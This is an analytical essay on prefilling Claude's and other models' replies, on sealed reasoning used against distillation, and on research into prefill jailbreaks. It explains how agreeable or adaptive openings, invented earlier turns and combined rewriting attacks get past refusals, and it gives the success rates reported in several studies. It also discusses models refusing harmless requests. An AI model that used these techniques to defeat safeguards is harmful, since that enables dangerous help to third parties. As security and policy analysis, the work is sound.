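It is often better to correct a finished step in the history than to point out the mistake in a new message. Anthropic's prompting tutorial, in a passage that Willison quotes, warns that Claude is "more likely to make mistakes when you make mistakes". The warning is about typing errors in prompts, but the reason given, that Claude is sensitive to patterns, should apply to errors in its own earlier turns as well. An agent that wrote the wrong file name in its third step may copy it in the tenth. If the developer edits the third step, the wrong name is no longer there to copy. (On the newest Claude models, such an edit can also invalidate the reasoning that came after it.)

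Anthropic says that developers used prefilled reminders to refresh the model's context from time to time, and now suggests putting those reminders in the user's turn. On most of its recent models, developers can also add system messages partway through a conversation. These messages have the same authority as the original system prompt.

Some agent software ends its requests with an assistant message but doesn't depend on the model to continue it. According to Agno's *Append Trailing User Message*, this can happen during reasoning, and for newer Claude models Agno adds a user message that by default is just the word "continue". The developer cormierjohn, who used Claude through the data company Databricks, wrote a small program that deleted the final assistant message from each request because the server rejected it. This worked where the prefill was "incidental", but software that relied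 on prefill to shape the output produced worse results with no error message.

Most agents would therefore need only small repairs if a provider withdrew prefill. Banning inserted turns would do far more damage. The case for prefill rests mainly on its use for enforcing exact formats, for continuing a reply from an exact point, and for a third purpose that providers have more reason to worry about.

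### Steering around refusals

Anthropic lists steering around "unnecessary refusals" among the ways customers used prefills. A model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and the developer's product then fails a legitimate user. Rewording the request may not help, but a prefill often does because, as Qi and colleagues found, many refusals depend on the first few words of the reply.

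The best-known example is a harmless test from 2023. Anthropic tested whether Claude 2.1, which could read about 500 pages at once, could answer a question whose answer was in a single sentence deep inside a long text. It scored 27%. Willison (2023) reported in *6th December 2023*, a set of short blog notes, that the score rose to 98% when the reply began "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs* explained that the opening seemed to overcome the model's tendency not to answer from one sentence, especially one that looked out of place.

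The model could evidently find the sentence in most cases but did not answer from it. This is good evidence that a few words can stop a model from wrongly declining to answer. It is weaker evidence about safety refusals, which have a different cause. The figures also come from Anthropic's own test of a three-year-old model.

A prefill can also get past a refusal that was correct. Suppose a hospital's training tool asks which common medicines are dangerous together, and the model refuses. The developer starts the reply with "The main combinations to avoid are", and the model answers. Someone who wants to poison a relative could send the same question and opening. The provider cannot tell the two apart from the text alone, because the poisoner can also claim to be a hospital in the system prompt.

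Supporters of open access can fairly argue that the developer often has better information than the model for deciding whether an answer is appropriate. A hospital, for example, knows its staff and its purpose, while the model receives only a few lines of text. This is a good argument when the developer is honest, but the provider has to set a rule without knowing which developers are honest.

Anthropic now says that Claude is much better at refusing only when it should, and that clear wording in the user message should be enough without a prefill. If that is right, honest developers have less need to get past refusals, while people with harmful aims need to as much as before. A growing share of the refusals that prefills get past would therefore be correct. This makes getting past refusals the weakest reason to keep prefill on current models, although it was a reasonable one when models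 more often refused requests they should have answered.

### Who answers for the reply

Another argument for access does not depend on any single use. Developers agree to the provider's usage terms when they open an account, and they are responsible for the products they build. They already write the system prompt, choose the tools and supply the conversation history, and they can change the reply after it arrives. A developer who wanted to show an end user an offensive sentence could type it, so a rule against writing the model's first words does little to protect end users from the developer. On this view, the provider should treat prefill as one more setting and act against customers who abuse it. The provider is fairly well placed to do so because it receives the prefill as a separate, labelled message that it can inspect.

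This argument is persuasive where the harm would come from the developer's own product, but much less so where the developer, or someone posing as one, wants dangerous information that only the model can supply. Usage terms do not stop someone who never intended to follow them. They can open an account under a false name or use a stolen key, and by the time the provider closes the account, they already have the answer. Anthropic also offers zero data retention for ordinary API requests to many of its models, which can leave fewer records to investigate afterwards.

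The comparison with the system prompt also has a weakness. The model can refuse to follow instructions in a system prompt, but a prefill fixes the opening of the reply whether or not the model would have written it. Developers value prefill for this reason, so they can hardly argue that it adds nothing to the control they already have.

If a chat product lets end users edit the model's replies and continue from them, the developer has given that access to people the provider may know nothing about. The argument from responsibility therefore supports prefill, at most, for customers whom the provider has identified and can hold to account, and only if they keep it from anonymous users.

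## The case for closing or sealing the assistant's turns

A technical limit applies to every request from the start, including those from anonymous end users and those made with stolen API keys, whereas providers usually close an abuser's account only after the harm has happened. A provider can close the start of the reply so that only the model can write it, or seal the model's stored reasoning so that developers can send it back but cannot read or change it.

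OpenAI's only known explanation for not offering prefill is about safety. Anthropic has both closed prefill and sealed its models' reasoning, for different published reasons. It says that developers no longer need prefill and that sealed reasoning is harder for rivals to copy.

### A check on the order of messages

A server can block prefill just by checking the role of the last message, without a second model or a judgement about whether the text is harmful. Do calls this check the strongest and simplest defence against prefill attacks.

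A check on message order can reject prefills regardless of their wording. Accepting prefills and filtering out the dangerous ones is much harder because so many different openings work. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, whose earlier work Do cites, found that even a small change in punctuation could greatly alter an opening's success rate, and they thought attackers had barely begun to search for good ones. A filter trained on known openings would probably miss many new ones.

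A provider could also allow only openings that set a format, such as a curly bracket. Do's tests offer weak evidence against this compromise. GPT-4o resisted all the basic agreeable openings, but sometimes answered when the request asked for JSON and the supplied text opened a JSON object. However, GPT-4o appears to have started its own object, so the wording of the request may have made the difference. A model can also still refuse inside the first field. But a JSON field can hold any sentence, so the provider would have to decide how much of an object still counts as format.

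OpenAI seems to have given up a useful feature for the sake of safety. The engineer Do quotes ruled out prefill because it gets around some of the safety training, but also wished OpenAI could release it and called it "super nice for prompt engineering". The comment is a forum reply rather than formal policy, but it contains the clearest safety reason anyone at a major provider has given for withholding the feature.

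Blocking prefill also makes ordinary safety tests, in which the model chooses its own first words, more informative. If customers can prefill, the provider also needs to know how the model behaves after an unlimited range of openings that it would almost never write itself. Without prefill, ordinary tests are much closer to what customers can do, although customers may still be able to insert earlier assistant turns.

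Do's claim that the check "has no impact on normal usage" goes too far, because prefill was itself a normal use. The check also catches requests that end with an assistant message by accident, and Agno reported silent failures and malformed requests as a result. These accidental failures are fairly easy to repair, so they are a small objection to the check, and developers who relied on prefill have a stronger one.

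The check also protects only the servers that run it, so Do advises companies to test their models with prefill even if their API blocks it, because a change of settings or a move to another host could re-enable prefill.

### Anthropic's stated reason

Anthropic's published reason for dropping prefill is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary, which has nothing to do with safety. Its migration advice includes a replacement for each use. For JSON, for example, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, an API feature that restricts the reply to a format the developer specifies.

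This explains why the removal should do little damage, but not why Anthropic removed the feature. Anthropic could have left it in place for customers who still used it, and rejecting prefills broke working code. The company must have seen some advantage in the change, even if only simpler software to maintain.

Two documents from the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 report the removal of prefilling, but neither gives a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes in a footnote that the public API no longer lets users prefill incomplete assistant turns. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more*, a summary for web developers, lists the removal among the breaking changes and names two replacements.

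The system card shows that Anthropic took the removal into account when it judged the model's safety. In an automated audit, a version of Claude Opus without harmlessness training ran about 2,400 test investigations of Opus 4.6 and scored them. Anthropic let this auditor keep using prefill because prefill helped a little in getting Opus 4.6 to describe itself. But for the scoring, Anthropic added a note that behaviour after a prefill offered no "opportunity for real-world misuse" and should not count towards many of the scores. It also had the auditor use fewer prefills and more inserted turns than in past audits.

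Anthropic therefore recognised that removing prefill had closed a route to misuse, but that does not prove it removed prefill for this reason. It kept accepting prefills on its older models for months, which it would hardly have done if it considered them an urgent danger. But safety could still explain the decision for new models, since a more capable model can give more dangerous help. Safety was probably one of several reasons, though this is an inference from how Anthropic tested the model.

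### Models that reason before they answer

Prefill's old conflict with thinking is also a plausible technical reason, because a prefill puts visible words where the model's reasoning would otherwise start.

A provider could avoid the conflict by letting the model reason first and then inserting the developer's opening at the start of the answer. But if the model had decided to refuse or to ask a question, the opening would contradict that decision. A provider that relies on reasoning to catch harmful requests has grounds to reject both designs, because inserting the opening before the reasoning skips it, and inserting the opening afterward can override its conclusion.

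Even so, Claude models do not always reason before replying. Even models whose thinking Anthropic describes as always on can answer an easy question directly, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says that a response with no thinking block is normal. The main exceptions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which think before almost every reply when the developer sets effort, the control for how much work the model does, to high or above. At high effort or below, developers can turn off thinking on Haiku 5.5 and the reasoning before the reply on Sonnet 5.5. In those cases, the API could continue a prefilled opening without displacing any reasoning, but it still rejects the request.

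Forced tool use, in which the developer requires the model to call a tool, is a useful comparison. A tool is a function, such as a database search, that the model can ask the developer's program to run. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that with forced tool use, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. Claude Fable 5 accepts forced tool use even though developers cannot turn its thinking off, so Anthropic can evidently let developers determine how a reply starts on a model that normally reasons first.

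Anthropic has since withdrawn forced tool use from most of its newer models, including Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists this change alongside two others: developers cannot disable thinking, and thinking blocks are tied to the model and the conversation. These changes suggest that Anthropic wants its strongest models to decide for themselves whether to reason before they act. Anthropic does not give this as its reason for removing prefill, which it did months before changing forced tool use.

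### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic uses the term "preserved thinking" for the history check on thinking blocks and the rules on which models and accounts can use a block. Each block has a signature field containing an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning. Developers can ask for a readable summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the original.

When the developer's program sends a reasoning block back, the API first checks whether the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed. If they haven't, the server decrypts the reasoning and includes it in the model's input, so Claude can build on its earlier work. If something has changed, the API returns an error that usually identifies the change, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected blocks, in which case the response lists them.

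Resending the same request does not clear the error, because the mismatch remains. The drop setting also does not help if someone has altered or shortened the signature itself, because the API then treats the block as invalid rather than as a valid block in a changed conversation.

Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning secret. The server has to decrypt the reasoning for the model, so a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to print it.

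Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Accounts created before 31 August 2026 are still exempt on four current models, unless a request uses the setting that controls whether the API returns an error or drops the block. This avoided suddenly breaking many existing customers' applications, but anyone with an older account can still edit the history on those models.

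### Protecting the reasoning from rivals

The stated purpose of preserved thinking is to make distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs, harder. Written reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because the new model can learn the steps as well as the answer. Anthropic describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to distill models without permission, and calls editing earlier turns a common and publicly documented technique for doing so.

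Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that a model trained on Claude's reasoning may gain capabilities it would otherwise lack, such as skill at cyberattacks, without the safeguards Anthropic built around Claude. The concern is reasonable, but the check also protects Anthropic's business, and either motive would be a reason to adopt it. Anthropic gives no figures for how much reasoning people extracted by editing conversations or how far the check has reduced this, so outsiders cannot tell how well the check works.

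The check does little to stop Claude itself from giving a harmful answer, and Anthropic does not present it as a safeguard against that. With the drop setting, a developer can rewrite the history and still get a reply, but without the affected reasoning. The developer can also add an invented reply at the end of the conversation without failing the check. Losing the earlier reasoning prevents someone from copying it, but may not matter to someone who wants a dangerous answer.

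On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. Accounts are linked automatically if they belong to the same parent organisation on Anthropic's platform or to the same AWS or Google Cloud organisation.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the account rule. First, reasoning can contain private information. The reasoning is encrypted, so nobody can read it in a leaked transcript, but Claude could if someone sent the transcript back. Second, the rule makes it harder for distillers to move transcripts they have collected to new accounts after Anthropic bans the old ones. For several models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic can also leave out blocks from another account that is no longer in good standing.

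Reasoning generally moves only from less capable models to more capable ones. Fable 5.2 can use reasoning from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 cannot use reasoning from Fable 5.2. Anthropic says this restriction keeps reasoning from moving to less capable models with weaker safeguards. Without it, a distiller could take a block of reasoning from the strongest model and extract its contents through a less protected one. The rule also has a drawback for ordinary customers. When a Claude model refuses a request and the developer's program sends the request to a permitted fallback model, the fallback has to answer without the first model's reasoning.

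Developers can also ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the visible answer. Several recent Claude models may refuse such a request under a category called reasoning_extraction. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for refusals in this category that arrive before any output, saying it had measured few false positives there.

### Sealed reasoning at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI advises customers to preserve the history behind its encrypted reasoning to get good results, whereas Anthropic enforces a similar rule to prevent copying. But OpenAI has also hidden reasoning partly for competitive reasons. When it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for not showing users the raw reasoning.

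Google's Gemini API uses thought signatures, encrypted representations of the model's reasoning that developers return in later requests. Google presents them mainly as a way to keep the model's train of thought across turns. In its documentation for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, Google warned that a request would fail with a 400 error if a required signature was missing from a function call in the current turn. This rule ensures that developers return the reasoning, while Anthropic's check also covers everything before it.

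All three companies therefore withhold the original reasoning from developers. Anthropic, however, has gone furthest in publicly tying that reasoning to one unchanged conversation and using this restriction as a defence against distillation.

### The cost to agents that rewrite their history

Preserved thinking mostly affects agents, whose software often edits the conversation along the way. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses, and offers ways to do most of the same work without changing earlier messages:

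| What the agent's software does | Why the reasoning fails the check | What Anthropic offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old turns with a summary and keeps recent turns with their reasoning | The messages before that reasoning have changed | Compaction on Anthropic's servers (beta), which can keep recent turns word for word |
| Adds a reminder for one turn, then deletes it | A message is missing from the next request | A system message that stays in the history but that the model receives for only one turn (beta) |
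| Adds or removes tools | The list of tools has changed | Tool changes recorded as a new message (beta) |
| Rewrites the system prompt | The system prompt has changed | A new system message later in the conversation |
| Removes a password or personal data | An earlier message has changed | Nothing that keeps the later reasoning |

Anthropic thinks summaries made by the developer's own software are probably the most common reason a program needs changes. Anthropic's own compaction never triggers the error, and it can prepare the summary in the background while the agent keeps working. Developers can still use their own summaries, but they have to give up the reasoning attached to the recent turns.

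OpenRouter gives the example of a developer who reminds the model for one turn that the user cannot see a tool's output, then deletes the reminder before the next request. On an account with the check, the deletion invalidates every thinking block after that point. With the new kind of message, the developer leaves the reminder in the stored history, and Anthropic stops showing it to the model after that turn, so it uses no further tokens.

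Passwords and personal data are harder, because the developer has a good reason to edit the conversation history and no alternative. Anthropic tells developers who remove such material to remove every later thinking block as well. This is sensible even if distillation is not a concern, since the encrypted reasoning may repeat the removed material and the developer cannot read it to check. But an agent that came across a password early in a long task then has to continue without most of its earlier reasoning.

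Dropping the blocks keeps an agent running, but Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens. The model may have to repeat earlier reasoning. On Fable 5.2, output tokens cost $40 per million and input tokens $8, so redoing a piece of reasoning costs five times as much as sending it back once.

Leaving the history unchanged also lets developers benefit from prompt caching. When the start of a conversation is identical to that of an earlier request, the API can reuse its previous work, which lowers cost and response time. Editing an early message invalidated the cache even before Anthropic introduced the check, so many well-built agents already avoided such edits, and the check changes little for them.

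The burden falls mainly on outside developers whose software manages its own history. Users of Anthropic's own products, including its coding tool Claude Code, don't have to change anything because those products handle thinking blocks automatically. A company that sells a competing coding agent built on Claude has to adapt to rules set by a supplier that is also its rival. Several of the replacements are still in beta, and Anthropic tells developers to check whether each is available on their cloud platform.

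## How much harm a prefilled opening makes possible

Both sides accept that a prefilled opening can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They disagree about how much this adds to what a determined user could get anyway by rewording the request, repeating it many times, or prefilling an open-weight model instead.

A little algebra separates the questions. Suppose someone wants harmful help from a closed model and will turn to the best alternative if they fail. Let b be their chance of getting the closed model's answer without prefill, by the best other method they know, and a their chance when they can also use prefill. Let V be how useful the closed model's answer would be to them, and W how useful the alternative would be. Without prefill they can expect help worth bV + (1 − b)W, and with it aV + (1 − a)W. The difference is:

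added help = (a − b) × (V − W)

Attack studies mostly measure how often an attack succeeds with prefill. Some also measure how often it succeeds without prefill, but few provide much evidence on how useful the model's answer is or how good an answer the person could find elsewhere. A 99% success rate is therefore consistent with almost no added harm, if the person could have succeeded without prefill or found an equally good answer elsewhere.

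### Attacks on commercial models

The best-known early results concern Claude. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked seven models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined an agreeable opening with a long set of instructions on how to answer. They tested the attack on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10.

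Six of the seven models answered all 50 requests within ten tries, and Claude 2.1 did so within a hundred. The figure for Claude 2.1 is inflated, because GPT-4 gave full marks to some replies that copied the requested layout but contained no information. The opening alone, with one try and no instructions, succeeded on only 16% to 72% of requests, depending on the model.

A year later, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, tested six models through commercial APIs with all 520 AdvBench requests. They compared a fixed opening with an adaptive one, which a second model rewrote after each failure until the attack worked or reached a limit. A separate model judged the replies:

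| Model | Fixed opening | Adaptive opening |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 37% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 99% |

Claude's replies to the adaptive attack often broke off after a few words. Li and colleagues suspected that a separate filter had stopped them.

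They also ran two controls. In one, the user's message only asked the model to start with a given phrase, and this worked on about 1% of requests or fewer for every model. In the other, the prefilled text had nothing to do with the request, and the success rate stayed below 8%. So the attack needed both a suitable opening and the ability to impose it. This is good evidence that prefill gives customers something beyond what they could ask for in a prompt, though more elaborate prompts did far better than this simple request.

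In a 2026 study, Do found much lower rates. The test sent each model 420 probes, in 14 variants, designed to obtain malicious code or the model's hidden system prompt. The paper reports testing eleven models but gives results for only ten. Hosts rejected the requests for three of those ten. Among the seven that accepted the supplied text, success rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%.

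These figures are hard to use as a measure of prefill's effect, because the study did not include the same probes without prefill, and the most successful variants also included invented earlier turns. Some of the successes were minor, too. In one published example, Gemini wrote a single line of code that makes a web page show a pop-up message, the standard classroom demonstration of a common security flaw.

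### Attacks on open-weight models

Researchers can test prefill on open-weight models without a host's software interfering. In *Sockpuppetting*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three simple openings on three small models. They used the first 100 AdvBench requests, with Gemma-3-27B as judge. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests. With the attack, at least one of the three openings succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B.

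Qwen refused direct requests most reliably but complied most often after a prefill. Gemma often followed the prefill at first and then refused. Deeper safety training is meant to produce this behaviour, which may explain much of Gemma's lower score.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is by far the largest of the five studies. The researchers tested 50 models with 23 kinds of opening and five versions of each, for 115 tries per request. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two judge models scored each reply. A try succeeded only if both judges found the reply harmful and the one that graded in more detail also rated the help as strong and actionable.

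Most models answered more than 95% of the requests at least once. Across six large recent models, an opening that made a general promise to help succeeded on an average of 20% of requests, a promise that named the topic on 47%, and the best strategy on 74%. Larger models were not generally more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

Some models that reason before they answer were more resistant. Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 75% of requests under at least one strategy, but only 32% under the most effective single strategy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 25% when the researchers prefilled its reasoning, but it answered every request at least once when they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer.

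### Why the success rates differ so much

Struppek's team and Do both tested an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, apparently the same one or a closely related one. Struppek's team reports a success rate of 96.6%, and Do reports 0.7%. Most of this difference probably comes from how they counted successes and what they asked the model.

Do divided successes by the total number of probes. Struppek's team asked whether any of 115 tries had worked on a given request. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

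1 − (1 − p)^K

Three tries with a 50% chance each give an 87.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, from an earlier comparison that gave one attack 392 tries per request and its rival one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. The team also sent Llama-2-7B 160 supposedly harmful requests with no attack, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as harmful.

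Real tries are not fully independent, because some requests are harder than others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two better openings in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's test each worked on roughly three-quarters of the requests. If the two were independent, at least one would have worked on about 94% of the requests, but all three openings together reached 90%. On Gemma, the three together did no better than the best one, because they mostly succeeded on the same requests.

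Do's figures can be recalculated per request in the same way. If the 420 probes were spread evenly over the 14 variants, each variant had 30. If these were the same 30 requests each time, Gemini's 66 successes could have come from as few as five requests or from all 30. The share of requests that succeeded with at least one variant could then be anywhere from 17% to 100%, and the published rate of 15.7% per probe doesn't narrow that range.

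Both ways of counting are valid, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant for a person who can easily retry. In the studies, however, a judge picked out the successful reply. Someone who knows too little chemistry to write the instructions may also know too little to tell which of 115 replies is right. Each attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice the account.

The choice of judge can change a result just as much. When Struppek's team sent requests to Qwen3-Next Instruct without a prefill, one judge found a harmful reply for 70% of them and the other for 11%. They agreed on a harmful reply for only 7%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested prefill alone on Claude 3 Haiku, the attack's success rate with ten tries was 98% according to GPT-4 and 32% according to a simple rule that checks the wording.

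Chouldechova and colleagues explain why using one judge throughout does not make a comparison fair. The expected measured rate is:

(share of harmful replies the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models each give in to half of the requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so it labels 60% of all replies harmful. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it labels 46% harmful. The models are equally safe, but the second appears safer by 14 percentage points.

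Researchers also differ in what they count as an answer. In several of the reasoning models Struppek's team tested, the harmful material appeared in the reasoning and was often followed by a refusal. The team counted these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense when the model runs on the user's own computer, where the user can read the reasoning. If a provider hid the reasoning, though, its customers would receive only the refusal.

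Test requests vary in how harmful they are. Chouldechova's team took 160 requests from another study and sent them to Llama 2. When they examined the requests, they found questions about how adult websites sell subscriptions, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. ClearHarm avoids this problem, but it is a much narrower test, focused on the most serious misuse. Do's Qwen3-30B result consists entirely of leaked system prompts, with no malicious code. Such leaks can embarrass a developer but rarely endanger anyone.

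Finally, the tests differ in their models and in the rest of the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every request in Andriushchenko's test, but only 12% after the fixed opening in Li's. Andriushchenko's prompt included a long set of instructions, while Li's test used more requests, a different judge and possibly a later version of the model. The instructions probably account for much of the gap, because the rate in Andriushchenko's test fell to 36% without them.

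A single success rate for "prefill" therefore means little. Comparisons within one study are much more informative, because the requests, judge and number of tries stay the same.

### Success with and without prefill

Three of the studies allow such a comparison on a range of models:

| Study | Model | What both tests shared | Without prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Long instructions, one try | 92% | 92% |
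| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Long instructions, one try | 0% | 76% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Long instructions, one try | 48% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rewritten request | 38% | 73% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rewritten request | 64% | 74% |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Rewritten request | 82% | 92% |
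| Struppek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain request, 115 tries | 93% | 98% |
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Plain request, 115 tries | 83% | 99% |
| Struppek and colleagues | Qwen3-2507-Instruct 235B | Plain request, 115 tries | 0.6% | 97% |

Prefilling the opening of a model's reply raises the success rate of attacks by between 0 and 96 percentage points. The increase is small for models that were already easy to attack, but it can be very large for models that otherwise refuse well, which weakens the claim that prefill access adds little risk.

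The last three rows probably overstate how much prefill helps a determined user, though. Struppek's team compared prefill with repeatedly asking the plain question, and a determined user would try something cleverer. Andriushchenko's team tested one such alternative without prefill. They added a string of characters that had worked on GPT-4 to their instructions for Claude and allowed up to a hundred tries. This method had a success rate between 96% and 100% on Claude 2.0, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but failed completely on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

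On four of the seven models, prefill mostly saved the attacker some effort. On Claude 3 Opus, it raised the success rate from 0% to 100% within ten tries, although a method not tested in the study might have worked as well.

Li's results also show that prefill can be more useful to an attacker when combined with another attack than when used alone. The table's rewriting attack, ReNeLLM, disguises the request inside an invented task. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it succeeded 64% of the time, while the fixed opening alone succeeded 4% of the time. Adding the fixed opening to the rewritten request raised the rate to 74%, and adding the adaptive opening raised it to 86%, though part of the adaptive opening's gain may come from the extra tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding the fixed opening nearly doubled the rewriting attack's success rate. A provider that tested prefill only by itself would have thought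 it almost harmless on these models.

Prefill attacks also take little computing time. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis needed about seven hours on a data-centre graphics chip to run and judge all their simple openings on all three models. An older attack that searches for a disruptive string took about 64 hours for the same number of requests, and on Llama and Gemma it did hardly better than no attack. Their version of the older attack was weaker than most published ones, so the difference in success is less reliable than the difference in computing time.

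Someone who can only copy a short program gains a lot from prefill, while an expert with time to spare may gain little. The less skilled users matter even if each one is less dangerous, because there are many more of them and they are the people an ordinary refusal is most likely to stop.

### The same access on open-weight models

Supporters of open access can also point to W, the value of the alternative, because closing prefill on a commercial API protects nobody from someone who can get equally good help by prefilling an open-weight model.

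Such a person may not need prefill. People publish "uncensored" versions of open-weight models, with parameters edited to remove most refusals, and Struppek and colleagues used one to write most of their openings. They also compared uncensored models with prefilled originals on ClearHarm. With five tries and no prefill, the uncensored version of Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 78% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct 92% and GPT-OSS-120B 98%. With all prefill strategies combined, the originals answered 75%, 97% and 100%, respectively.

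The quality of the answers differed more. Struppek's team had GPT-5.2 compare pairs of harmful answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled model's answer better in 87% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the uncensored version's answer better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two Qwen models. So prefill is one of at least two good ways around a refusal on open-weight models, and which one produces better answers depends on the model.

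This argument is strong for most of what the studies tested. AdvBench consists largely of broad requests, such as a plan for hacking a database or a guide to identity theft, which a mediocre model can answer in general terms. Where V and W are about equal, even a jump from 0% to 100% on a closed model adds almost nothing to what the person can do.

### Whether the answers are any good

An answer that a judge calls harmful may still be inaccurate. None of the five attack studies had experts check the dangerous instructions. Struppek's team say that checking them would require sensitive expertise. They expect most of the answers to be correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. That is a reasonable guess for general facts, but the team's requests needed little reasoning and included no difficult technical ones.

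Researchers can measure accuracy indirectly by attacking a model and asking it questions with known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, then used eight attacks to get past those refusals. The attacks worked, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This suggests that a successful attack might often produce a useless answer.

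Newer models lose much less accuracy when attacked. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 attacks to Claude models and measured their accuracy on five tests of biology and scientific reasoning. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the average loss was 12% on the test that relied most on recalling facts and 22% on the one that needed the most reasoning.

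Neither study isolates the effect of prefill, and 19 of Zhu's 28 attacks hid the question in a cipher that the model had to decode first. Attacks without a cipher reduced the stronger models' performance very little. A prefill leaves the question in plain language, so its effect should be closer to that of the attacks without a cipher, unless it prevents the model from reasoning.

Struppek's team measured that exception. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96% of a set of mathematics problems. When the team skipped its reasoning and prefilled the start of its answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost every strategy. It lost only 5 points with an opening modelled on the way GPT-OSS begins to reason, and the same kind of opening got past refusals on 92% of harmful requests. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing under most strategies.

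Poor accuracy offers some protection on tasks that need long reasoning, but this protection weakens as models improve or attackers learn to keep the reasoning intact. Poor accuracy protects least when the dangerous information is a fact the model can recall. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a large loss of accuracy when arguing that a frontier model is safe, and their advice seems right for prefill too.

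### What the strongest closed models add

The best reply to the comparison with open-weight models is that the strongest closed models can do more harm. Struppek's team, whose results supply much of the evidence for the comparison, note that open-weight models are still less capable than the latest closed ones. In late 2026 the best open-weight models remained some months behind. If only the closed model can plan a difficult attack or find the error in a failed experiment, V is much greater than W. A gain of ten percentage points in success on the closed model could then matter more than a gain of 96 points on a model that anyone can download.

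The same reasoning suggests that prefill on any one closed model adds less harm over time. As open-weight models catch up, W rises towards V, and once it gets close, refusing prefill prevents little harm. A provider could sensibly refuse prefill on its newest models and still accept it on much older ones. Anthropic's current rules roughly fit this pattern, although it has not given this as the reason for them.

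The size of the effect on the newest closed models is uncertain. The most recent Claude model tested with prefill in any of the five studies is Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer models may refuse more firmly after a harmful opening, and separate filters may catch harmful text they still write, so a could be much lower than it was for Claude 3 Opus. But b should also be lower for a model that resists other attacks, and the effect depends on the difference between a and b.

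Prefill mostly adds little harm for ordinary harmful requests, because open-weight models already answer them. That argument is much weaker for the few requests where a leading closed model is clearly better than any model a person could download. In comparative tests, prefill often made attacks substantially more successful on models that otherwise refused well, and successful attacks are reducing the best closed models' accuracy less and less.

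## Whether rewritten earlier turns leave the same gap

Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to continue a reply that a customer has started, but both accept complete replies earlier in the conversation that their models never gave. A customer can therefore still write an earlier reply in which the model agreed to help. If this works as well as a prefill, refusing prefill adds little protection and inconveniences honest developers.

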